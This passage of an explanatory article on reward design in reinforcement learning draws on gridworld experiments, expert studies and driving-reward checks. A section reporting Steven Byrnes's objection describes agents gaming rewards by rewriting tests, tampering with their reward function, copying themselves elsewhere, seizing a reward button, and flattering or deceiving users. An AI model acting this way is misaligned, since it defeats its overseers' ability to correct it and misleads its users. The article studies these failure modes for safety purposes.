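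Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, by an average of 52% on a normalised scale. On harder tasks, they correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few were negatively correlated.

Unlike the earlier methods, a language model starts with some information about cause and effect. Random search in the Hungry-Thirsty world can discover the usefulness of water only by chance, but a language model given source code showing that a thirsty agent cannot eat could write a thirst penalty on its first attempt. It might also make the penalty so large that agents learn to stay at the water. Eureka's score would reveal this only if the training runs were long enough for agents to learn that behavior.

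### Rewards from measured experience

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a similar scheme for agents that serve people. According to *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which summarises their chapter of that name, rewards should come from an agent's experience of its environment instead of from "human prejudgement". Prejudgement means rating a plan by how good it looks before anyone has tried it. An agent helping someone get fit would learn from what happened after the person tried its plan.

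In their proposal, a neural network combines measured signals, such as heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps, into one reward. The user's reports of satisfaction then adjust the network. The agent learns from the combined reward at the lower level, and the user's satisfaction is the objective at the upper level. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) notes that the reward could change with the user's goals by adding new measurements and dropping old ones.

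A step count would have the same role here as water in the Hungry-Thirsty world. An agent that learned from this reward would want steps for their own sake, though few people do. If the agent pushed the user to walk on an injured knee, the user's complaints should lower the reward's weight on steps.

According to The Decoder's *the next leap in ai depends on agents that learn by doing*, Silver and Sutton think this kind of correction could improve safety. An agent in constant contact with the world could learn to recognise unintended consequences, and user feedback could refine its reward. They also expect real-world processes, such as medical studies, to slow reckless progress.

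In the experiments with two-level learning, Dabney and Barto could discard a life in which the agent never ate and start another. This proposal lacks that advantage, because an agent that advises a person gets its feedback from that person's life, which can't be restarted.

### Byrnes's objection

In *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning from experience, but argues that their plan for controlling these agents will fail. He says that nobody, himself included, knows of a reward function that would keep such a superintelligent agent from trying to kill its programmers and users.

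He distinguishes between two kinds of failure. One is *specification gaming*, in which the reward function rewards something the designer did not want. In the racing game Coast Runners, for example, a boat scored points by going in circles while on fire. An agent rewarded for code that passes tests may likewise replace the tests with ones that always pass.

In *goal misgeneralization*, the reward may be right, but the agent judges its plans by learned value, which can differ from the reward in new situations. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some people with an addiction take medication that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward function. We approve when people do this, but a designer who relied on the reward function to control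 an agent would not want the agent to edit it.

Developers usually deal with both failures by watching the agent, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and thinks it works well today, but he expects it to eventually fail catastrophically. Experience corrects an agent's values only after the agent has carried out a plan, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its reward function.

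User feedback in Silver and Sutton's scheme is a debugging loop of this sort, with a network making the changes, so the objection applies directly. An agent can also game satisfaction ratings by flattering or deceiving the user.

In a comment on the post, one reader suggested that developers may have to solve reward gaming anyway to build extremely capable systems, in which case the solution would arrive along with the danger. Byrnes replied that he expects ordinary debugging to fix the dishonesty of current language models, but that he, Silver and Sutton have in mind systems that rely much more on reinforcement learning. Another reader expected such fixes to work in every case that developers test but fail in more extreme ones.

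Another reader's reply concerned two-level learning itself. An agent can't learn from its own mistakes if every mistake is fatal, and the reader argued that people survive such dangers because evolution did the learning for them. On this view, designers should also do much of the learning outside the agent, because otherwise the agent would be drawn towards seizing control of its own reward signal.

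Byrnes replied that evolution works partly through reward. Falls killed many of our ancestors, so we have an innate fear of heights, from which each person learns flexible ways of avoiding cliffs. He also thinks that agents come to want the things that have preceded reward, and not necessarily the reward signal itself. An agent rewarded whenever someone presses a button will probably want the button pressed, and will seize it if it can, but may not want to tamper with the wires behind it. By the same reasoning, a fitness agent could still come to want high ratings without wanting its user to be satisfied.

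One reader also asked what would happen if circumstances changed faster than anyone could edit the reward. Byrnes said he had no complete plan, but thought that understanding human social instincts would probably help. He thinks a solution probably exists, because some very capable people have good values.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that gaming will return as a serious problem because reward functions are written in code, not in natural language. Systems like Eureka also have this problem, because even if the language model understands what the designer meant, the agent learns only from the program the model wrote.

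None of the experiments with two-level learning can show whether Byrnes is right about superintelligent agents. But his point about irreversible actions does not depend on superintelligence. Two-level learning has worked in settings where the only loss from an agent's bad life was computing time.

### The objective still has to come from somewhere

All these methods need a number for the upper level to optimise. In the Hungry-Thirsty world this number is easy to get, because the designers defined fitness as the count of meals eaten. Sorg gives the example of a self-driving car whose designer penalises crashes and rewards arriving. The car then drives on the shoulder, because its objective doesn't penalise that. The designer might not have thought of the shoulder until it happened. Sorg sets this problem aside and assumes that designers know what they want.

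Mathewson considers letting reward functions evolve, as they did in animals, and thinks it could work but might take a long time. People would still have to decide whether the resulting behaviour was good. Their judgements are hard to turn into a number, because people disagree with one another and sometimes change their own minds from one day to the next. A search that optimises these ratings will also optimise for their flaws.

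As in the Boxes world, a learned reward depends on the lives that the outer process has scored. The network could prepare its agents for a swap because the swap came every 250 episodes in training. If the objects kept their values, the same penalty would drive agents away from the better object for no reason. Zheng and colleagues showed that a learned reward can still work after a change in the agent's controls or learning method, but the task stayed the same in those tests.

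## Checking that the reward still encodes the task

Rewarding a means to a goal can make the wrong behaviour the best one. For example, if the penalty for thirst is large, an agent may earn more by staying at the water than by eating. Such a reward can also work with one learner and fail with another, even if the best behaviour is the same for both. Booth and colleagues studied both problems in the Hungry-Thirsty world. They call a reward function *valid* in an environment if the behaviour that is best under the reward is also best by the designer's objective. A reward function encodes the task if it is valid in every intended environment.

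Their term for a reward that suits only some learners is *reward overfitting*. Let D₁ be a narrow set of learning contexts, each made up of an algorithm, its settings and an environment, and let D be the wider range of contexts that matters. A reward function r₁ is overfitted to D₁ if there is another reward function, r₂, such that

score(r₁, D₁) > score(r₂, D₁), but score(r₁, D) < score(r₂, D)

The score is the designer's objective, averaged over agents trained in those contexts. The optimal reward function for a bounded agent can easily be overfitted in this sense, because the search selects it to suit that agent. This does no harm while the agent stays the same. But suppose researchers tune a reward, then remove one component of the algorithm to test whether it was useful. If performance drops, they can't tell whether the component was useful or the reward was only fitted to the algorithm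 that included it.

### Rankings that change with the learner

To see how common overfitting is, Booth and colleagues gave each of the four numbers in the reward one of nine values between −1 and 1. They dropped rewards that plainly favour staying at the water, then trained ten Q-learning agents on each of the remaining 5,196 for 2,000 episodes and counted the steps on which the agents were fed. They ranked the rewards by this count, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again.

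They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, this is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| What changed | Rewards ranked | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
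| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Algorithm, the other four pairs | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A tau of 0.07 means that if one reward beats another at a discount factor of 0.99, it has only about a 54% chance of also doing so at 0.8. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since each ranking uses ten agents per reward, and rankings from two runs with identical settings would also differ somewhat.

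Noise cannot explain the most extreme cases, which Booth and colleagues retested with 1,000 more agents per setting. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents were fed for about 6 steps per 200-step episode when the discount factor γ was 0.99, and about 47 when it was 0.8. A likely reason is that an agent that receives −1 on every step has to lower its value estimates towards −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 when γ is 0.99 but only −5 when γ is 0.8. The estimates therefore have much less far to fall before they settle when the discount factor is lower.

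The discount factor can also change which behaviour is best. At a discount factor of 0.5, a meal nine steps away counts for only 0.5⁹, or about 0.2%, of its value. A reward of 0.1 per step for being hungry and not thirsty is then enough to keep an ideal agent at the water.

The last three rows of the table include algorithms that use neural networks. DDQN is a version of Q-learning, while PPO and A2C adjust the policy directly. Training each agent takes minutes, so the researchers used only 107 rewards, all written by people. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents were fed for 232,055 steps over 5,000 episodes, and A2C agents for 107 steps. When the researchers repeated the test with 30 agents each, the averages were around 139,000 and 15,000 steps. The gap shrank, as expected when retesting the most extreme of many comparisons, but remained large.

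For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the bare objective, [0, 0, 1, 1]. For Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99, the best of the 5,196 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. Neither gives any reward for relief from thirst, although the larger set included thirst penalties of 0.05, close to the best value of 0.04 in the original search. The agents here learned for 400,000 steps or more, against 75,000 in the original, so they probably needed less help from the reward. The usefulness of a drive for water in the 2009 experiment therefore depended on the learner and its lifetime as well as on the rules of the world.

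### What thirty experts wrote

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for this world. They call the participants experts, though the group ranged from advanced undergraduates to one postdoctoral researcher and included 17 PhD students. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and the ten whose agents ate the most earned a bonus. The first 12 struggled with the six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got the four-by-four grid.

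To test validity, the researchers used value iteration, which calculates the best policy from the rules of the world without trial and error. It starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly recalculates each value from those of the states that can follow, until the values stop changing. They ran it once with the expert's reward and once with the objective alone. If agents following the two policies ate equally often in 100 test episodes, the expert's reward was valid for that placement of food and water.

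Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were at neighbouring corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were as far apart as possible. Although the experts had been told that the locations would vary, and every available algorithm could learn from the objective alone, 97% of the experts added something to it.

Invalid rewards came mainly from the way most of the experts (83%) chose their numbers. They ranked the four conditions from worst to best and gave each a number to match. Being hungry and thirsty is worst, so it gets −1. Being fed and not thirsty is best, so it gets 1. Being hungry but not thirsty gets a number in between, often above zero. Each judgement is reasonable, but an agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so if the number in between is above zero, the agent can keep adding to its total by staying hungry but not thirsty.

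Only 30% of the experts mentioned this accumulation. One of them, P23, warned that with a positive reward for being hungry and not thirsty, the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food", but still submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which has that fault.

The researchers also tested for overfitting. They trained DDQN, PPO and A2C agents on every reward that an expert had tried, and counted the expert as overfitting if an earlier reward clearly beat the final one with at least one of the three algorithms. This was true of 15 of the 22 experts (68%) who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy case. The criterion is easy to meet, because "clearly" meant only four more fed steps per episode, and an earlier reward had to beat the final one with just one of the algorithms. It also ignores which algorithm the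 expert had chosen and was trying to do well with.

Some of the differences were too large for these objections to matter. P20 tried the reward [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], with which DDQN agents were fed for 138,092 steps in total, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], with which they were fed for 1,031. Divided by 100, the submitted reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the earlier one. The best behaviour is probably the same under both, so the agents likely did worse because the submitted numbers were larger, and neural networks can be sensitive to the size of rewards.

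### Staying at the water or travelling to the food

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why P23's reward works only when food and water are close together. Suppose moves never fail, the agent turns back as soon as it gets thirsty, and what matters is the average reward per step. Let a, b and d be the first, second and fourth numbers of the reward. The third seldom applies, so the calculation leaves it out.

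An agent that stays at the water is free of thirst for ten steps on average, then thirsty for one step while it drinks. It earns

(10b + a) / 11 per step.

Now suppose the food is D moves away and the agent travels. It stays free of thirst with probability 0.9 on each step, so the average number of outward steps without thirst is

m = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(D−1) = (1 − 0.9^D) / 0.1

A drink lasts ten steps on average, which leaves 10 − m steps for eating. The agent then walks back as far as it came, which takes m steps on average, and drinks. It is thirsty for all m + 1 of these steps. The whole cycle takes 11 + m steps, so the agent earns

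(mb + (10 − m)d + (m + 1)a) / (11 + m) per step.

On the four-by-four grid, food and water are 3 moves apart in the easiest placement and 9 in the hardest. P23's reward gives these averages:

| Distance | m | Staying at the water | Travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 moves | 2.71 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| 9 moves | 6.13 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

When food and water are 3 moves apart, the agent does better by travelling between them, but when they are 9 moves apart, it does better by staying at the water and never eating. The better choice switches between 6 and 7 moves, so a designer who tested this reward only with food and water close together would not find the problem.

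*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) provides an independent check on the calculation. It used value iteration on a four-by-four grid with food and water at neighbouring corners, and found that the best policy is fed for about 96 of 200 steps. The calculation gives 106 for a distance of 3, so it is somewhat too favourable to travelling, but correcting it would not change either comparison for P23's reward.

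The same formulas give a limit on how much a designer can safely pay for being hungry and not thirsty. With rewards of the form [0, b, 1, 1], staying and travelling earn the same when

b = 11(10 − m) / (110 − m)

| Distance | Where it occurs | Largest safe b |
|---|---|---|
| 3 moves | Four-by-four grid, easiest placement | 0.75 |
| 5 moves | Six-by-six grid, easiest placement | 0.61 |
| 9 moves | Four-by-four grid, hardest placement | 0.41 |
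| 16 moves | Six-by-six grid, hardest placement | 0.20 |

The limit depends on how far away the food is. The further the agent has to travel, the less of each drink it has left for eating when it arrives, and the more the steady reward for staying at the water is worth by comparison. Someone who considers only which condition is better would have no reason to expect this dependence.

Punishing thirst instead of rewarding its absence has the same problem, because a travelling agent is thirsty for m + 1 steps per cycle, while an agent that stays at the water is thirsty for only one. With rewards of [a, 0, 1, 1], staying becomes the best behaviour at 9 moves once a is below about −0.7, and at 16 moves once it is below about −0.25. Another expert, P5, noticed while working that a large penalty for being hungry and thirsty would hurt the agent on its way back to the water. The winning reward from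 the 2009 search passes the check even at 16 moves, where travelling yields about 0.020 per step and staying about −0.014.

### A valid reward that agents fail to learn from

Passing this test does not guarantee that a learner will find the best behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues trained agents on several rewards for the four-by-four grid, using three algorithms related to Q-learning, 18 combinations of settings and ten random seeds. The table below gives the average number of fed steps in a 200-step episode at the end of training for five of these rewards. The last column comes from the simplified formulas.

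| Reward | Fed steps per episode | Best behaviour at 9 moves |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] | 51.8 | Travelling |
| [0, 0, 10, 10] | 49.7 | Travelling |
| [−5, 0, 3.25, 5] | 31.6 | Staying |
| [−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5] | 1.2 | Staying |
| [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1] | 1.6 | Travelling |

The third and fourth rewards differ only in the second number. Raising it from 0 to 1.5 cut the average number of fed steps from 31.6 to 1.2.

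The last reward's second number, 0.2, is well below the limit of 0.41 for this grid, so travelling should be best no matter where the food is. Yet agents trained on this reward hardly ate, and they did far worse than agents trained on the third reward, which is invalid when food and water are far apart.

The way Q-learning explores probably explains this. An agent that happens to drink then collects 0.2 per step, so its estimates for staying near the water rise above zero, while its estimates for everything it has not tried remain close to zero. The agents in this experiment acted at random on at most 15% of steps, and a few random moves rarely take an agent to the food before it gets thirsty. When the second number is zero or less, the agent gets no such reward for staying near the water.

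Subtracting 0.2 from all four numbers may fix the problem. This gives [−0.25, 0, 0.8, 0.8] and leaves the best behaviour unchanged, because every episode has the same length. Muslimani and colleagues did not test this reward, and an agent using it could still learn badly for other reasons. But a designer who wants to favour relief from thirst should probably use a smaller penalty instead of a positive reward, as the 2009 search did.

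### Testing a reward before relying on it

These results suggest a procedure for checking a reward in any world small enough to solve:

1. Write down the objective separately, and keep it for scoring even if the agent never receives it as reward.
2. Use value iteration to find the best policy under the reward and the best policy under the objective. Score both by the objective.
3. Do this in the most extreme environments the agent could face, such as the shortest and longest distances between food and water. A reward that works at an average distance may still fail at the longest.
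4. Train agents on the reward with different algorithms, learning rates and discount factors, and train others on the bare objective for comparison.
5. Add up the reward for a few whole histories, including one in which the agent obtains the means and never reaches the end. Check that the totals put the histories in the right order.

The second and third steps would have caught the invalid rewards in the study. The fourth would have caught [−0.05, 0.2, 1, 1], which passes the others. The last step needs no training or value iteration, so it is the easiest to apply to larger problems.

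If a reward fails the second step, the designer may still be able to keep the subgoal. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes agents that behaved badly when given a handcrafted reward for a set of subgoals. Using an optimisation method to calculate the reward for the same subgoals fixed the problem, so the handcrafted values were at fault.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. The first should stay fixed, but the designer can tune the second along with the learning rate. They add that software for automatic design often chooses the reward first and tunes everything else afterwards, so it may miss better combinations. Singh and colleagues avoided this in their search by tuning the reward and the other settings together.

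Knox gives the same advice in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* and suggests plotting both totals during training. If the total that includes the extra reward keeps rising while the total for the task falls, the agent is earning extra reward at the expense of the task, which a designer cannot detect by recording only one total.

### Checks for problems too large to solve

Value iteration isn't feasible for city traffic, so *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks that mostly require thought and a little arithmetic. The paper applies them to reward functions from 19 publications about self-driving cars, ten of which it examines in detail.

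One check is to take two histories that everyone would rank the same way and see whether the better one gets the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. In Knox's example, a car gets 1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. If it crashes after four good steps, its total is 3, while the parked car's total is 0. The researchers could calculate both totals for nine published rewards, and in seven of them the car that crashed had the higher total.

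The next check brings in risk. Suppose that a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. This puts the three outcomes in the right order. But setting out is worth as much as staying parked when the probability p of success satisfies

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. Under this reward, a car that crashes on anything less than one trip in six should drive. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 kilometres.

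All nine rewards failed this check. Even under the strictest, a driver would be acceptable with 2,000 times the crash rate that the researchers roughly estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. The largest safe b in the Hungry-Thirsty world is a similar point of indifference, with the water in place of the parking space.

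Knox and colleagues accept that a realistic penalty for crashes can teach a beginner never to drive, but they think the designer should fix this through the learning method. The designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Either way, the final reward still describes what people want.

Knox and colleagues also looked for rewards that describe how to do the task instead of what the agent should achieve. They found these in 13 of the 19 publications, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane. One reward penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. A reward for relief from thirst also fails this check, unless the designer adds it as potential-based shaping or has a good argument that it is safe.

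The designer can check for loopholes by taking a recorded history that contains some unwanted behaviour, editing out that behaviour, and comparing the total reward for the two versions. If the edited version has a lower total, the reward encourages the behaviour.

The remaining checks only give warnings. The reward may omit something people care about, such as passenger comfort, or count something twice, for example by penalising both collisions and repair costs. If a publication omits the discount factor or the conditions that end an episode, that suggests nobody thought hard about the problem.

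The last warning sign is that the designer arrived at the reward by trial and error, adjusting it until the agent behaved well. All eight teams who told Knox and colleagues about their process had done this, and so had 92% of the 24 practitioners whom Booth and colleagues surveyed about their latest reward function. Knox and colleagues consider trial and error legitimate when the designer is tuning extra rewards separate from the task's own, or when the agent's behaviour has shown the designer that the original description of the task was wrong. An example of the second case is a designer who sees a car reach its destination by driving on the shoulder for the first time.

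### Scoring a reward against a ranking

Comparing two histories can reveal a fault but does not show how well the reward does overall. Muslimani and colleagues extend the idea to many histories with what they call the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person puts a set of histories in order of preference, the computer puts them in order of their discounted return, and a version of Kendall's tau measures the agreement:

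(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the two orders agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result lies between −1 and 1.

In the driving example, the four options could be a successful trip (10), staying parked (0), a crash (−50), and a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, which is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks the gamble above staying parked, while a sensible person would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. That seems fairly high, even though the reward would send out a car with a 10% chance of crashing, because the coefficient gives every pair the same weight. The designer therefore still has to look at which pairs are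 wrong.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the histories start in the same way and never end. If episodes end, a small shaping term remains in the return. After 200 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, this term is 0.13 times the potential of the final state, which could reverse the order of two histories with nearly equal returns.

A study tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty world. They saw 12 recorded episodes, ranked by a "domain expert". With only the reward functions to go on, they chose the reward that produced better agents in 65% of cases. This rose to 93% when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and to 95% when they saw a chart of the two rankings as well. The participants also found the task less demanding with the coefficient.

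However, the domain expert was hypothetical, and the researchers produced the ranking themselves from the number of steps on which each agent was fed. They used the same measure to decide which reward was better. The study therefore shows that practitioners make good use of an accurate ranking, but not that a person can supply one. The researchers also did not count the time it would take to make one.

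*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a second study that used human judgements. Eleven practitioners each tuned eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of clips and chosen the better landing in each. All the participants could see the returns their weights gave to the clips, but only six saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

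With groups this small, one or two people could account for much of the difference, and the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points. The coefficient also saved little work, since participants who saw it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the rest. The researchers then automated the adjustments. Because the coefficient jumps whenever a pair changes order, they replaced it with a smooth approximation that a learning algorithm can optimize. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, the resulting rewards did as well as or better than those from the standard method of learning from preferences.

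The number of comparisons needed depends on the problem. In the Hungry-Thirsty world, coefficients from 12 episodes, which give 66 pairs when fully ranked, had a correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200 episodes. With 25 episodes, the correlation rose to 0.93. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) finds that in a racing game the coefficient predicts which agents people will prefer only once there are enough comparisons. Its system collected ten comparisons per round for at most four rounds, which was probably too few for the coefficient to help.

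The coefficient also depends on which episodes are in the set. If no episode in the set shows an agent drinking for 200 steps, a reward like P23's could get a high coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting episodes from half-trained agents with different rewards, so that the set includes many kinds of behaviour.

### When nobody can write down the objective

In the Hungry-Thirsty world, a designer can always settle a disagreement about a reward by counting the agent's meals, but most tasks that matter have no such count. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a way to build a reward from a description in ordinary language.

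The designer first lists everything the agent should do, then asks why each item matters and keeps asking until there is no further reason to give. For a trip, avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks are both ways of saving time, so only saving time stays on the list. In the Hungry-Thirsty world, the designer would cross off drinking, because the agent should drink only because it cannot eat while thirsty. The designer then chooses a measure for each remaining aim, such as the duration of the trip in seconds.

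This usually produces too many measurements. Shi and Knox draw a diagram of which measurements affect which others and use an algorithm to choose the cheapest set that covers them all. A measurement is covered if it is in the set or all its direct causes are covered.

This rule could bring back the means the designer has just removed. Being fed depends on being free of thirst and being at the food. If those two were easier to measure, the algorithm could choose them instead of eating. An agent rewarded separately for each could then sit at the water and collect half the reward. The designer can prevent this by marking the means as hard to measure in the diagram, but only after noticing the risk.

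The last step is to decide how much each measurement should count. The computer generates two outcomes, and the designer says which is better, for instance a trip that takes ten minutes longer or one that costs five dollars more. The computer selects each new pair so that the answer will rule out about half of the remaining possible weights. With two measurements, only the ratio of the weights matters, so an angle between 0 and 90 degrees can represent it. Seven answers narrow this angle to a range of less than one degree.

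These questions are about whole outcomes, so the designer never has to assign a number to a momentary condition, the step where most of the experts in the Hungry-Thirsty study went wrong. However, a single mistaken answer can permanently rule out the right weights. Shi and Knox present only the theory, so it is still unknown how well people can answer such questions.

Even a carefully fitted reward may not be safe to maximise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* argues that a stand-in for the true objective must meet demanding standards to be safe to maximise, and that apparently natural simplifications often fail to do so. It suggests using rewards learned from people to help learn a policy, not to specify the task.

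The same caution can apply to a hand-written reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a robot whose designer, Alice, specified rewards for the types of terrain she had in mind. She would have penalised lava, but she didn't think of it. When the robot comes to lava, its terrain detector produces a meaningless reading, and the reward for driving across could be anything. In this approach, the robot treats her reward as evidence of what she wanted in the environments she considered, and tries to infer what she would want in others. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, since many of their experts wrote rewards that were right when the food was near and wrong when it was far away.

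## When circumstances change and the means is pursued as an end

A designer can check a reward only in the environments they think of, and the agent may end up in others. A reward for relief from thirst makes sense because a thirsty agent cannot eat. If the environment changed so that the agent could eat while thirsty, drinking would no longer help it eat, but the reward function would still reward it for relieving its thirst.

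### If a thirsty agent could eat

Suppose an agent has learned to travel between food and water, which are three moves apart, and thirst then stops preventing it from eating. The designer would now like it to stay at the food and eat on every step. To determine whether it would, the following calculation compares the average reward per step, assuming that moves never fail. The calculation does not come from any published source.

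An agent that keeps to its old route drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back. A full cycle takes 13.7 steps on average. The agent is hungry and thirsty for 3.0 of them, hungry and not thirsty for 3.4, fed and thirsty for 0.7, and fed and not thirsty for 6.6, so it is fed about 53% of the time. An agent that stays at the food soon becomes permanently thirsty, and then gets the reward for being fed and thirsty on every step.

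| Reward | Staying at the food | Old route | Time fed under the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0] | 0.50 | 0.62 | 53% |
| [−0.05, −0.01, 1.0, 0.5] | 1.00 | 0.28 | 100% |
| [−0.05, −0.01, 0.1, 0.6] | 0.10 | 0.28 | 53% |
| [0, 0, 1, 1] | 1.00 | 0.53 | 100% |

The first reward is the one expert P23 submitted in the study by Booth and colleagues. Before the change, it was valid at three moves. Afterwards, the agent still earns more reward by leaving the food whenever it gets thirsty, so it won't learn to stay with more experience. It eats as much as before but misses almost half the meals it could now have.

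The search by Singh and colleagues selected the second reward, under which the agent stays and eats. This result is partly luck, because only the average reward for a meal mattered in the original world, and the third reward in the table has the same average, 0.55. The search therefore had no good basis for choosing between the two, yet they lead to opposite behaviour after the change.

The first three rewards all favour relief from thirst in a hungry agent, so a thirst term alone does not determine whether the agent keeps leaving the food. That choice now depends heavily on how much the agent loses by being thirsty while fed, which hardly mattered before. If the rewards have the form [−p, 0, 1 − p, 1], where p is a penalty for thirst that applies whether or not the agent is hungry, then at three moves the agent keeps leaving the food only if p is above about 0.64.

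The best behaviour also depends on distance. With P23's reward, the old route is still slightly better at five moves, but from six moves on the agent does better by staying at the food. At nine moves, the change fixes a fault in the reward. Before the change, the best behaviour was to stay at the water and never eat, which earned 0.45 per step. Staying at the food now earns 0.50.

An agent with the bare objective could also keep walking to the water for a while, because it has learned that eating while thirsty achieves nothing. It has to try eating while thirsty again, perhaps by a random action, to find out that this is no longer true. Once it has tried often enough, its estimates change and it stays at the food. Experience can correct the mistake in this agent's learned values, but it can't correct P23's reward, because an agent with that reward is already doing what the reward favours.

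Potential-based shaping would avoid the problem. The proof that it leaves the best behaviour unchanged holds for any rules of the world, so it still applies when the rules change. A designer who had used a potential to encourage drinking could therefore leave it in place, although it might slow the agent's learning of its new routine.

### The three-state example

P23's reward reflects a benefit that drinking used to have. A reward can also fail without any change in the world, by reflecting a benefit that the means still has. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study this kind of failure in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They call something a person wants for its own sake a terminal goal, and something a person wants because it leads to a terminal goal an instrumental goal.

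Their example has three states, and in each the agent can choose to move or stay:

- In the *common state* the reward is 0. Moving takes the agent to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε, and otherwise it remains where it is.
- At the *instrumental goal* the reward is −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- At the *terminal goal* the reward is M, a large number. The agent then goes back to the common state.

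Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. A round trip takes 102 steps on average, nearly all of them spent waiting in the common state. It earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst is −1 per step, which the agent gets by going to the instrumental goal and staying there.

Now suppose the designer wants to encourage the agent to reach the instrumental goal, and raises the reward there from −1 to 5, only a twentieth of the reward for the terminal goal. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects 5 on every step, whereas a round trip earns 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step. So the agent stays, which is the worst it can do under the original reward.

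The theorem concerns a particular way of getting the reward wrong. Let r be the true reward and V\* the value of each state under the best policy, measured as the extra reward the agent can expect in the long run, compared with the average, from starting there. A mistaken reward r̂ *conflates* the two if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V\*

for some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The positive number c and the number k only change the scale and the zero point. β is the degree of conflation, so at 0.03 the reward is 97% true reward and 3% value.

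In the example, setting the common state's value to 0 gives the instrumental goal a value of 97.1 and the terminal goal 99.0. The two are close because an agent at the instrumental goal has already got through the long wait. Mixing in 3% of these values gives rewards of 0, 1.9 and 100. Staying at the instrumental goal then earns 1.9 per step, compared with about 1.0 for a round trip, so 3% is enough to produce the worst behaviour. With these values of ε and M, the threshold is about 2%.

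Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen however slight the conflation. For any minimum degree of conflation greater than zero, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the average mistaken reward has an average true reward of −1.

The environment has to be chosen after the degree of conflation, because it must be extreme enough for that degree. In a given environment, a small enough error may do no harm, as with conflation of 1% here. The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises its long-run average reward without discounting, that there is only one best policy, and that the mistaken reward is exactly a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues say that real rewards are unlikely to meet this last condition, and they leave a more general theorem to future work.

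They expect similar trouble wherever an environment has two properties. First, some states give high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Second, other states lead to high reward and are easy to revisit, but give well below average reward themselves. The original Hungry-Thirsty world has both properties when food and water are far apart, because thirst limits how often the agent can eat, while water is always available.

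Once thirst no longer prevents eating, the agent can be fed on every step, so the first property no longer holds. P23's reward still fails at three moves. A designer can treat the two properties as a warning that a small error may have serious consequences, but a reward without them can still be unsafe.

### When people's choices mix means with ends

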